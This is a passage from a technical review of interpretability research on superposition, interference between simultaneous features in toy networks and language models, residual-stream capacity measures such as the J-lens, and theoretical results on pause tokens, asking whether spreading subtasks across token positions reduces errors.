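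Suppose each neuron has a random positive or negative weight for each input and no bias. To read the AND of two features, a probe adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for those features have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of neurons whose weights have different signs. If both features are active, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with different signs partly cancel, so the first group has a higher average output after the ReLU. If either feature is inactive, the two averages are equal and the probe's output is close to zero. As more of the other features become active, the signal weakens and the noise grows, but a wider layer compensates.

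This needed no training, and no later layer has to use the result. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain an earlier finding that probes can read arbitrary XORs from language models. An XOR is true if exactly one of two properties is true. For the tungsten question, a probe might find the combination "first addend 74, second addend 6" in a layer that holds both numbers, even if that layer doesn't help add them.

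A probe can also find a feature that the network can't use for further computation. Many probes only test whether some boundary separates the inputs that have a property from those that don't. Hänni and colleagues give an example of two properties that each pass this test, even though no feed-forward layer can compute their AND in a form that also passes. Some inputs lie so close to the boundary that a tiny change would flip the answer. The researchers therefore require every reading to be within a fixed error of 0 or 1, and they show that a layer can combine features that meet this stricter condition.

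*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* places a successful probe near the bottom of its scale of evidence. Stronger claims require an intervention, in which researchers change the feature and measure how the network's behaviour changes.

### Would training find these solutions?

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Hänni and colleagues see their result on random weights as theoretical evidence that training could find such weights, since many ANDs can already be read out before training starts. A network would only have to learn which ones to use. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their mechanisms in small networks trained by ordinary methods.

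Training might also find worse weights than the constructions do. The constructions work for nearly any combination of active features, including two subtasks that have never occurred together, but training puts little pressure on a network to handle rare combinations well. Two lookups might therefore interfere even though better weights exist at the same width.

A trained network might also do better than the constructions suggest. The constructions use features that are either on or off, with only a few active at once. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of features in real networks are sparse. If related calculations share neurons, or the model does its two lookups in different layers, the formulas for independent circuits could overestimate the interference.

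## Do small trained networks show this competition?

The constructions above use hand-designed weights. To see what training does when functions outnumber neurons, researchers have trained networks small enough to analyse in detail. Training usually made these networks either drop some functions or compute all of them less accurately. The outcome depended on the loss (the error measure that training minimises) and on how many inputs were active at once.

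### An advantage with another source

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. Each input was usually zero and otherwise a random value between −1 and 1. One neuron can compute one of these functions exactly, so the obvious solution computes the function for 50 inputs and ignores the rest. An ignored input causes no error when it is negative, because the correct output is then zero, and an average squared error of 1/3 when it is positive. Averaged over all 100 inputs, the squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input.

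The trained network beat this baseline when few inputs were active, so its neurons seemed to be jointly computing all 100 functions. Braun and colleagues also split the trained weights into components, most of which served a single input. When they removed half of the components but kept the one for the active input, the output barely changed.

But the neurons had more to do than compute ReLUs. The network placed its 100 inputs along random directions in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. Such directions overlap by about 0.03, so the stream delivered each input to the output together with a little of the other 99. The neurons also had to correct this leakage. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, proved that the set-up is equivalent to a plain network without a residual stream, trained on the target

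$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the matrix M contains the corrections and mixes the inputs with one another.

The advantage disappeared when M was zero, which suggests that it didn't come from computing ReLUs in shared neurons. To test whether the mixing had only helped training find a good solution, Bhagat and colleagues also took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without mixing. The loss immediately returned to the baseline. When they increased the typical size of the entries in M, the loss fell until that size reached about 0.03 and then rose.

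They couldn't fully explain the trained network. Weights they derived from M alone also beat the baseline, but by less than the trained network did. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that the curves come from single training runs. Still, the original advantage is no longer good evidence that the network computed 100 functions in 50 neurons.

With the mixing still in place, the same experiments did show an effect of load. Networks trained on sparse inputs produced each output at roughly 70% of its correct strength, and did worse when Bhagat and colleagues tested them on denser inputs. Networks trained with each input active at least 20% of the time dedicated one neuron to each of about half the inputs and barely responded to the others.

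### How the loss decides between dropping and blurring

A short calculation shows why squared error gives this network no reason to share neurons once the mixing is gone. Suppose one input is active with the value 1. The correct output is 1 in its own place and 0 in the other 99, so the correct outputs for all 100 inputs form the identity matrix I. The network's actual outputs form a matrix A. Because everything passes through 50 neurons, A has a rank of at most 50, and no such matrix can come closer to the identity than

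$$\|I - A\|^2 \ge 100 - 50 = 50$$

Ignoring half of the inputs gives exactly this total, an error of 1 for each of the 50 ignored inputs. A network that treats all inputs alike can at best match this total, by outputting each input at half strength and leaking a little into the other outputs. The table assumes that this leakage is even.

| Solution | Error in an input's own output | Squared errors, average per input | Fourth powers of errors, average per input |
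|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore half of the inputs | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Treat all inputs alike | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

The two solutions have the same squared error when only one input is active. With two active inputs, sharing neurons gives a larger error, because a negative input can cancel a positive one in a neuron that serves both. A fourth-power loss penalises one large error much more than many small ones, so it favours treating all inputs alike.

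Elhage and colleagues' toy models did share dimensions under squared error, but they applied a ReLU to their outputs, which removed much of the leakage. Here the outputs are linear, so all the leakage counts as error.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained the network on the ReLUs alone, with two of the 100 inputs active on average. When trained on squared error, it learned half of the functions and ignored the other half. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of the solution that ignores half. They also tried other exponents from 2.5 to 8, and all of them spread the error evenly.

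They then worked out how the fourth-power network does this. Each input activates 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. Two inputs share few neurons, so the output layer can distinguish them. When the researchers moved one input's activation values onto a second input's neurons, the strongest output was always the one for the second input. The set of neurons therefore identifies the input, much as the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues do.

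The overlap between these sets largely determines the error. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built networks with only three adjustable numbers from random sets of neurons. The best of these, which kept overlaps small, had a loss 1.12 times that of the trained network. When overlaps were not kept small, the loss was 1.7 to 2 times as high.

Sharing also weakened the outputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that they averaged about 81% of the correct value. An active input leaks into the outputs of inactive ones through shared neurons, and scaling all the outputs down limits this leakage. By the rank argument above, a network with outputs at 81% has an average squared error of at least 0.69 per input, compared with 0.5 for ignoring half of the inputs. So the shared code is better only if large errors count for much more than small ones. Language models train on a different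 loss, based on the probability they assign to the correct next token, so neither result predicts whether they would drop a subtask or compute it less accurately.

Heimersheim co-authored all three papers, so the correction comes from within one group of researchers. Concurrent work by Gibson, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention, provides some outside support. Gibson found similar codes in a network that had to identify which inputs were active.

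### Circuits that use every neuron

The fourth-power experiment kept the average number of active inputs at two, but Newgas (2025) varied it in *Compressed Computation*. His networks had to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, the task Hänni and colleagues designed their layer for. In his standard setup, the network had 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs, and each example had exactly three active inputs.

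Training didn't find the sparse connections of that design. Every neuron connected to every input, with one of two weights, typically 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore form four groups, depending on the signs of their two weights. This table shows their outputs with a small bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs:

| Active inputs in the pair | Weights + + | Weights + − | Weights − + | Weights − − | Readout |
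|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Only the first | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Like the probe for random weights, the readout subtracts the groups with mixed signs from those with matching signs, then multiplies the result by 4. Other active inputs add noise to every neuron, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons. But since every neuron contributes to every output, each additional active input disturbs the readings of all pairs.

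Newgas estimates that the variance of this noise is proportional to s²/d, where s is the number of active inputs and d is the number of neurons. By this estimate, doubling the number of active inputs doubles the noise's standard deviation, and bringing it back down takes four times as many neurons. For stored features, the same doubling raises the standard deviation by 41%. The estimate relies on approximations that Newgas doesn't prove.

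With ten or more active inputs, training began to find much worse solutions, particularly when the layer had no more neurons than inputs. In one of them, the output for a pair was about 0.4 when one input was active and 0.8 when both were, so the network was adding the inputs instead of computing their AND. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a calculation failing when many inputs are active at once, although Newgas trained a separate network for each number of active inputs and didn't systematically measure where the failure begins.

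The circuit stayed dense even when the layer had enough neurons for each pair to have its own. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours spreading a calculation over many neurons. Two lookups in a language model might therefore share neurons, and interfere with each other, even if the layer has enough neurons to separate them. The fourth-power network used only about 11% of its neurons for each input, but the two studies differ in task and loss, so it's hard to say which kind of circuit is more typical.

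Newgas argues that, in very large networks, dense connections are more accurate than the sparse design when few inputs are active. At the size of his standard network, even the sparse design would connect each input to about two thirds of the neurons. When Newgas froze the first layer at random weights instead of training it, the readout learned a similar pattern. The two-valued weights improved the loss over random weights only by a constant factor.

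### Holding inputs until they are due

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps what it needs in a single state vector that it updates at each step. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*, trained such networks to repeat each input after a fixed delay of k steps. The state has to hold the input due now and the k inputs due later, and the researchers call it *temporal superposition* when these inputs lie along overlapping directions. This is the toy experiment closest to the case of several intermediate results sharing one vector.

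In the simplest version, the network is linear and has one input feature. An input that is s steps old lies along a direction $w_s$, and the network reads its output along a direction $w_y$. Two terms in the expected loss describe interference:

$$\text{projection: } p\,\nu \sum_{s \ne k} (w_y \cdot w_s)^2$$

$$\text{composition: } p^2\mu^2 \sum_{s \ne s'} (w_y \cdot w_s)(w_y \cdot w_{s'})$$

Here p is the probability that an input is nonzero, and μ and ν are the mean and mean square of the nonzero values. *Projection interference* can occur with only one active input, which shows up in the output at the wrong time. *Composition interference* requires at least two active inputs, whose vectors can add up to one that looks like an input that never occurred.

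Composition interference is a case of simultaneous interference, so training on sparse data does little to prevent it. With values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 and p = 0.01, the coefficient of the projection term is 133 times that of the composition term.

In networks with a ReLU on the output, waiting inputs cause no projection interference if their directions point away from $w_y$, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training on sparse data moved the waiting inputs toward such directions. But when a waiting input and the input that is due are both active, the waiting input's negative contribution can cancel the other's, making the output zero. Sharma and colleagues suspect that this is why networks with linear updates and an output ReLU arranged their inputs differently when trained on denser data.

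They then gave networks with a two-dimensional state five input features of slightly different importance. The best network for each delay kept the following:

| Delay | Features kept | Directions per feature | Directions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

A feature needs one direction for each step from its arrival until it is due. No network used more than six directions. At a delay of 3, a second feature would have raised the total to eight, and the network dropped it altogether. Sharma and colleagues call this an all-or-none strategy, because keeping a feature for only part of the delay does not reduce the loss.

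Wider states kept more features. With ten features and a delay of 2, a two-dimensional state again kept two features. A five-dimensional state kept many more, with some interference. A ten-dimensional state kept all ten with almost no interference, even though the features needed 30 directions.

Dropping wasn't the only outcome. In preliminary experiments with random delays, the networks often placed several features along the same line, which merges them.

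The table shows the best of 100 training runs for each delay, and such results were not typical. Sharma and colleagues also trained 1,000 networks with a single input feature for each combination of network type, delay and sparsity. Depending on the combination, 8% to 54% of the networks met rough criteria for the expected arrangement, and the range was 8% to 31% for the type of network in the table. They note that training is very difficult with only two dimensions.

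Some networks still failed to learn the right readout at a width of 100 dimensions, with 75 features and a delay of 2. None failed this way after the researchers replaced the ReLU with a version that lets gradients through for negative inputs. A feature can therefore be missing because training went badly, even if the vector had room for it.

The recurrent state is like a single token position because everything in it shares one vector. But a recurrent network adds the input from each step to that same vector, while a transformer has a new vector for each position. The task also requires only storage, unlike the tungsten question.

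These studies support the premise that more simultaneous activity causes more error, but none varies the number of token positions, so they don't test whether spreading the work across positions would help. No published study of a toy transformer seems to vary the number of subtasks and positions independently. Such an experiment would keep depth fixed and block attention between the working positions. If crowding causes the errors, adding positions should reduce them, and so should widening the residual stream at a single position.

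## Do large language models run short of room at a single position?

The small networks above made more errors when more inputs were active at once. Researchers can look for the same effect in a large language model by comparing its accuracy on combined subtasks with a baseline, the accuracy expected if its errors on each subtask were independent. Suppose a model gives the first element's atomic number correctly 90% of the time and the second element's 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets both right 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8), so only a score below 72%, not merely below 80%, is a sign of interference. The tungsten question also requires an addition, and if the model adds correctly 95% of the time, the baseline for the final answer falls to 68%.

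Errors often aren't independent, because some elements are harder than others. Suppose the model always gets familiar elements right, while its accuracy on obscure ones is 80% in first place and 60% in second place. If half of the elements are obscure, the averages are 90% and 80%. With those averages and no interference, the model gets both elements right 74% of the time if every question pairs two familiar or two obscure elements, but 70% if every question mixes the two kinds. A careful test would therefore calculate the baseline separately for each question, from the model's accuracy on those two elements. It would also need many questions, because with 500, a shortfall of four percentage points is only two standard errors.

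Two other explanations are harder to exclude. A question with two parts is longer, and length alone can lower accuracy. The two parts may also need the same circuit. For example, an attention head that finds the element in a question might have to divide its attention between tungsten and carbon. If recalling two atomic numbers causes interference but recalling an atomic number and a capital city doesn't, a shared circuit is a more likely cause than a crowded residual stream. A second token position could help with either problem, because the model applies all its weights again there, while a wider residual stream would help only with crowding.

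### Two tasks in one prompt

*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy generally fell when models had to complete an additional task alongside the target question. But accuracy also fell significantly when the researchers scrambled the order of a problem's statements without adding a task, and some of the largest drops came from changes that made the reasoning harder to follow. A model can evidently do worse because it has trouble connecting the relevant information, so a drop under a second task doesn't by itself show that the model ran short of room.

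*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* shows how much prompt length can matter in a counting experiment. The model had to solve a problem and count a sequence, then reply with both answers. With one problem, based on a grid, Gemini 3.7 Flash could count sequences only 81% as long as it usually could. In a control prompt of the same length, the answer to the problem was already printed, so the model only had to copy it, but the figure still fell to 91%. The difference between 81% and 91% wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.24), so solving the problem may have added nothing to the effect of the longer prompt.

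*Instruction Capacity* (2026) offers finer control over the load. The model gets a text of random nouns and a list of rules, each of which replaces one noun with another. The experimenter sets the number of rules, and a program checks every replacement. But the model writes the text out word by word and needs at most one rule for each word, so it never has to apply two at one position. If errors increase with the number of rules, the model might be failing to find the right rule in the prompt.

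*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* mixed an arithmetic problem into a sentence, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =...". Adding the arithmetic made GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini rely more on plausibility. It widened the gap in accuracy between plausible sentences, such as "The cocktail was blended by the bartender", and implausible ones, in which the cocktail blends the bartender. Doing two tasks therefore had a specific effect, but the words and numbers alternate along the sequence, so the model can process them at different positions. None of these tests confines both tasks to one position.

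### Preparing for later tokens

Even on ordinary text, a language model has to predict the next token at each position, and it can also calculate things there that later positions will need. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested whether these two jobs compete. They distinguished two explanations for why a position contains information about later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model calculates something there that is useful only later. In the *breadcrumbs* explanation, whatever helps with the next token also happens to help later, so the model needs no extra computation to prepare.

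Training normally adjusts the calculation at a position both to improve the prediction there and to improve later predictions that read from it. Wu and colleagues removed the second influence by blocking the training signal from later predictions to earlier positions. They called this *myopic* training and applied it to GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
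| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic training, reading earlier positions from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The third row measures the competition. Its model benefits from the preparation that the ordinary model did at earlier positions, but does none itself. If preparing took up much room, this model should predict the next token far better than the ordinary model. Its loss was only 0.02 lower, which corresponds to giving the correct token about 2% more probability. In the second row, the loss rose by 0.12 without preparation, so preparation was useful, but only slightly.

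Wu and colleagues also designed a task that requires pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer transformer received a random number x and a switch. It had to output x if the switch was off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding positions if it was on. The ordinary network calculated each sine at its own position, although this did not help the output there, and added up the ten results later. Training did not reward the myopic network for calculating sines in advance, so it had to calculate all ten at a single position. The myopic network's normalised loss was between 0.97 and 1.26, compared with at most 0.1 for the ordinary network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

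This looks like crowding, and spreading the calculation over positions solved it. The sines don't depend on one another, so the working positions didn't need to exchange information. Collecting the results took little room because attention added them up along a single direction. But the experiment didn't vary the network's width, so it doesn't show whether a wider network could have calculated all ten sines at one position.

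The GPT-2 result is now mainly of historical interest. In the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the benefit of pre-caching grew with size. This doesn't mean that competition between subtasks grew too, since a larger model may prepare more because it has more room. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) later measured how much information a model's internal computation contains about tokens further ahead. The information declined steadily with distance on text from a formal grammar, but stayed comparatively high on a task that requires planning. The study did not measure whether preparing for later tokens made the models' next prediction worse.

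### Do only seven directions survive?

A much more drastic limit appears in work by Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. They asked how a small change to the residual stream before the first layer affects the stream after the last one. For each layer they calculated the *Jacobian*, a matrix that describes the layer's response to any small change, and they multiplied the matrices of all layers together. The product stretches or shrinks different directions by different factors, its singular values $\sigma_i$. They summarised these factors as an effective rank:

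$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

If all 4,096 directions had the same factor, the effective rank would be 4,096. In Llama 3.1 8B it was 6.7. In OLMo 3 7B it was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so training causes much of the reduction. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven directions survive in Llama, and that this limits how many independent features can get from the input to the output in one pass.

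The effective rank can't support that conclusion, because it squares the factors, which lets the largest ones dominate. Suppose a network multiplies seven directions by 1,000 and leaves the other 4,089 unchanged. Its effective rank is about 7.1, even though it has lost nothing. Factors this uneven are realistic. In single layers of Llama, the largest factor was between about 100 and a million times the smallest. Fernando and Guitchounts point out that Golden (2025) found an even lower stable rank, between 1 and 3, in Llama 3.2 3B. But the stable rank has the same problem, because it divides the sum of the squared factors by the largest squared factor.

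A Jacobian also describes only small changes around one particular state. The sensitive directions can differ between inputs, and a nonlinear network's response to small changes may not predict its response to large ones. The calculation passed each position's vector through the layers by itself, so attention could not use context from other positions.

Even a correct limit on what gets from the first layer to the last would be of little use in answering the tungsten question, because the model doesn't have to carry 74 through every layer. It can calculate the number halfway through, and the effective rank is higher when the change enters later and has fewer layers left to cross. For the last layer alone, the effective rank was about 436. The low value for the whole network does show that some directions affect the output far more than others, so errors along those directions could be especially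 harmful.

### What the J-space can hold

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic looked for a limit in the content of the residual stream. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they compare part of that content to the *global workspace* from a neuroscience theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared store of limited capacity that many processes in the brain can read. They ask whether models have a store with similar functions, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

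Their tool is the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. It starts from the effect of a small change in the stream at layer ℓ and position t on the final stream at the same position or a later one, t′. It then averages this effect over positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

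Multiplying a stream by $J_\ell$ and passing the result through the model's output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A high score means that the stream would, on average, make the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication by $J_\ell$ and works less well in early layers.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the top J-lens words included "arithmetic" in early layers, then "nine" and finally "seven". The J-lens can show intermediate results at a position where the model is writing something unrelated. Such content also affects the model's answers. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across many layers, accuracy on two-step reasoning questions fell to near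 zero, although the model could still classify text and recognise correct answers to multiple-choice questions.

The *J-space* consists of all vectors that the model can form by adding up a small number of J-lens directions with positive weights. To see how many directions the model uses at once, the researchers approximated each residual stream with more and more J-lens directions, stopping when another one improved the approximation by less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, the median number of directions was around 25. These directions accounted for at most 10% of the stream's variance beyond what random directions did.

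The researchers found sparsity, meaning that few J-lens directions are strongly active at a time. This limit doesn't come from a lack of dimensions, because the J-lens directions together span most of the stream, and 25 of them take up at most 25 dimensions. Interference between stored results doesn't explain it either, at least if the directions overlap like random ones. If 25 equally strong directions account for 10% of the variance, each accounts for 0.4%, so adding one more would raise the noise variance in the others' readings by only about 0.4%.

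The number 25 also depends on the method. The stopping rule leaves out weak content, and the J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so it splits a word like "blackmail" into fragments. An experimental lens for whole phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. That figure comes from rescaled activations, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier percentage, but the share of the stream that counts as workspace clearly depends on the lens.

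### Six unrelated words

Several active directions can belong to one idea, so to count separate ideas, the Anthropic researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and examined the stream at each comma. They counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 in any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present, however long the list became, and only one or two were present at a single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present once the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't read yet. The model was evidently representing the category rather than remembering the individual words.

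When the list switched from animals to colours, colour words displaced most of the animals after a single new word. A simpler explanation than limited room is that keeping the old words at each comma would have helped little. Attention can still read them from their own positions, and animals no longer help predict the next word once the list has moved on to colours. The experiment therefore shows only what the model keeps at a position when the task doesn't require more.

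If the limit of one or two words per layer applied to intermediate results, the tungsten question would be close to that limit. The model can store different things in different layers, but ordinary addition needs both 74 and 6 at once. Two numbers might still be easier to hold than two unrelated words, because they belong to the same category.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, consider 25 concepts a surprisingly high capacity, since most estimates for human working memory are three or four. But they suspect the method inflates the number, because several of the tokens may describe one object or scene. On their reading, the J-space may hold something closer to a single "state of mind" than dozens of independent items.

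Dehaene and Naccache also say that the Anthropic researchers have yet to fully demonstrate competitive, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace. The researchers added experiments on this while the commentary was in progress. In one experiment, they replaced a country's name with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries. Early layers represented the mixture roughly in proportion. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, the stream was usually close to what one of the two countries alone would have produced. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of an all-or-nothing transition. It is weaker evidence that a position runs short of room, because the sentence needed only one country. A model that settles on one reading of an ambiguous word may still be able to hold two different facts.

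### Two silent tasks at once

Another of these added experiments is the closest test of two subtasks sharing a position. The model again copied a sentence, but now had two silent tasks. It had to concentrate either on two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or on one concept and the problem 3² − 2. The Anthropic researchers looked for tokens where words from one task were in the J-lens's top ten and checked how often the other task's words were there too. For comparison, they used prompts with only one silent task to calculate how often this would happen if the tasks were independent, which is the earlier independence baseline applied to positions instead of answers.

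| Silent tasks | Other task present at the same token | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 46% | 53% |
| A concept and an arithmetic problem | 9% | 29% |

The two concepts shared tokens about as often as the baseline predicts, but the concept and the arithmetic answer mostly appeared at different tokens, for example fruit at "ook" and the answer at "on". The model therefore seems to have divided the concept task and the arithmetic between positions without being told to.

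Arithmetic performance also fell somewhat. The answer reached the top five somewhere in the response in 95% of trials when arithmetic was the only task, but in only 72% when the model also had to hold the concept. Longer instructions probably don't explain the whole drop, because holding two concepts also required longer instructions and barely reduced performance. A stricter control would pair the arithmetic problem with an irrelevant instruction of the same length.

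Dehaene and Naccache describe this as a moderate decline in the model's performance. But the model never had to state the answer, so the 72% is how often the lens detected it, and the model may have calculated it more often. Words related to the arithmetic could also push fruit words out of the top ten even if both remain in the stream. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, since farm animals didn't push out citrus fruits. The comparison also covers only layers from 67% to 92% of the model's depth, and the two tasks may have shared positions in earlier layers.

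These results are the best evidence so far that calculating at a position leaves less room for something else there, while holding two simple concepts doesn't. They fit the earlier finding that computing takes more resources than storing. But the cause could be a circuit that both tasks need rather than a lack of room in the vector, and the copied sentence gave the model many positions to use. It is unknown how much accuracy the model would lose with only one position for both tasks.

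## What would spreading the work relieve, and what must still be passed on?

According to premise 5, independent subtasks at different token positions need distribution and collection but no exchange.

The attention weights $a^h_{ij}$, which set how much position i reads from position j, make the premise precise. If S is the set of working positions, extra positions should help even when

$$a^h_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for every head } h \text{ and any two different positions } i, j \text{ in } S$$

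in every layer. Each working position may still read the question (distribution), and the answer position may read all the working positions (collection).

### How far the load falls

Suppose four independent subtasks each need 20 active intermediate features and produce one result. As in the earlier storage example, the stream represents a million possible features in 4,096 dimensions, and a reading above 0.5 counts as active.

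| Vector | Active features | Standard deviation of the noise | Expected false readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position that runs all four subtasks | 80 | 0.14 | 170 |
| Each of four positions that run one subtask | 20 | 0.07 | 0.0000004 |
| An answer position that holds only the four results | 4 | 0.03 | practically 0 |

Cutting the load to a quarter halves the noise, which is enough to remove the false readings. Quadrupling the width to 16,384 dimensions would do the same at a single position. In DeepSeek V3's wider stream, 80 features would cause only about one false reading, so spreading the subtasks would help little.

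The table leaves out everything else that a position represents. If every position also carries 60 features about the surrounding text, spreading the work lowers the load only from 140 features to 80, and the noise falls by 24% instead of 50%.

Spreading the work also reduces the load only if different positions do different work, as premise 4 assumes. If a working position starts on all four subtasks, it has 80 active features again.

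### How collection can bring the noise back

An attention head's weights add up to 1, so it returns a weighted average of what it reads. Suppose a head at the answer position gives each of the four working positions a weight of 1/4 and copies their streams $x_1$ to $x_4$ unchanged. Reading the first result along its direction $W_1$ then gives

$$W_1 \cdot \tfrac14 (x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4) = \tfrac14\Big(1 + \sum_k W_1 \cdot W_k\Big)$$

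where the sum covers all the other active features at all four positions. The result and the noise have both shrunk to a quarter, so their ratio is the same as if all four subtasks had run at one position. In this case, spreading has protected only the calculations at the working positions, where the nonlinear blocks had a cleaner vector to work with.

A network can avoid this in several ways. If each working position writes its result at three times the usual strength, the signal-to-noise ratio rises from about 7 to 19. The head could also copy only a subspace reserved for results, which leaves the intermediate features behind. Or the network could use four heads, each reading a single position, so each reading contains the noise of 20 features instead of 80.

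Averaging also loses the order of the results. If a head copies 74 and 6 from two positions in the same way, nothing at the answer position indicates which number belongs to tungsten. This doesn't matter for addition, but for subtraction the working positions would have to write "first number 74" and "second number 6" along different directions.

Choosing which positions to read can take width too. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, studied a task in which each position must output the average of q others, which the input specifies. They proved that a single attention unit needs width proportional to q to do this with error of order 1/q. A network that always collects from the same few positions could need less width.

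Brauer and colleagues measured how much attention the answer position paid to the fillers at layer 40 of DeepSeek V3. The fillers received 13% of its attention when there were 10 of them and 18% when there were 100, so the average per filler fell from 1.3% to 0.18%. A single head may still concentrate on one filler, but if the attention is spread evenly, a result at one of 100 fillers reaches the answer position very weakly.

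### One subtask after another at the same position

A network can also keep the load low at a single position by running the subtasks in successive groups of layers. If it erases the intermediate features after each subtask and keeps only its result, at most 23 features are active at once, 20 for the last subtask and 3 for the earlier results. The noise is then almost as low as with the subtasks spread over four positions.

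Running subtasks one after another at a single position uses more layers. If each subtask takes 10 layers, four of them take 40, which would leave DeepSeek V3 with 21 of its 61 layers for everything else. Four positions could finish the same work in 10 layers, plus at least one more to collect the results. A network that looks up four atomic numbers in sequence also has to store the lookup circuit four times, whereas separate positions can share one copy.

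### What extra positions can compute in theory

London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that extra positions allow some transformers to compute more functions. These transformers have a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits for each value, and their width grows in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input. With polynomially many pause tokens, they can compute exactly the functions in AC⁰, which are those that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates. Without pause tokens, they can compute only some of these functions.

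To show that pause tokens are enough, London and Kanade assign one to every gate in the circuit and one to every wire between gates. The position encodings, vectors that mark each place in the sequence, specify which positions each token reads. In one transformer layer, each wire token copies the value of the gate where the wire starts. In the next, each gate token averages the values from its wires, and the feed-forward block turns the average into 0 or 1. Two transformer layers therefore carry out one layer of the circuit.

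The other half of the proof relies on counting gates. Without pause tokens, a circuit with O(n^k) gates can simulate the transformer, for some fixed k. Some functions in AC⁰ need larger circuits than that, so the transformer can't compute them.

This proof allows a separate choice of weights for each input length. If one simple procedure has to generate the weights for all lengths, London and Kanade prove a strict gain only for a fixed depth and more than polynomially many pause tokens. They also show that when precision grows with log n, transformers with pause tokens compute exactly the larger class TC⁰, which also allows gates that test whether at least a set number of their inputs are 1. It is not known whether transformers can compute all of TC⁰ without pause tokens.

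The strict gain therefore depends on limited width and precision. If the width could grow as any polynomial in n, the circuits that simulate the transformer would no longer have a fixed maximum size. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, show that extra width adds nothing once a transformer has polynomially many extra positions and each can hold on the order of log n bits. They leave open whether a very wide transformer would still need the extra positions.

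But these limits have nothing to do with interference. In London and Kanade's construction, each pause position stores the value of a single gate or wire, along with the addresses it needs for reading. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) found that padding gives a somewhat different idealised transformer the power of TC⁰. Their model can also read individual values from the stream without interference from others. Each extra position in their construction represents one assignment of values to the variables in a logical formula, so n^k positions can cover all assignments of k variables at once. The extra positions help by adding room for parallel work.

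The construction also doesn't support premise 5, because gate and wire tokens have to read one another. A better example is the circuit that London and Kanade use for parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string of n bits is odd. Each of n pause tokens reads the whole string and computes one gate:

$$G_k = 1 \text{ if at least } k \text{ bits are 1, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The answer position then computes $G_1 - G_2 + G_3 - \dots$, which is 1 for an odd number of 1s and 0 for an even number. With three 1s, for example, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Computing parity this way needs only distribution and collection.

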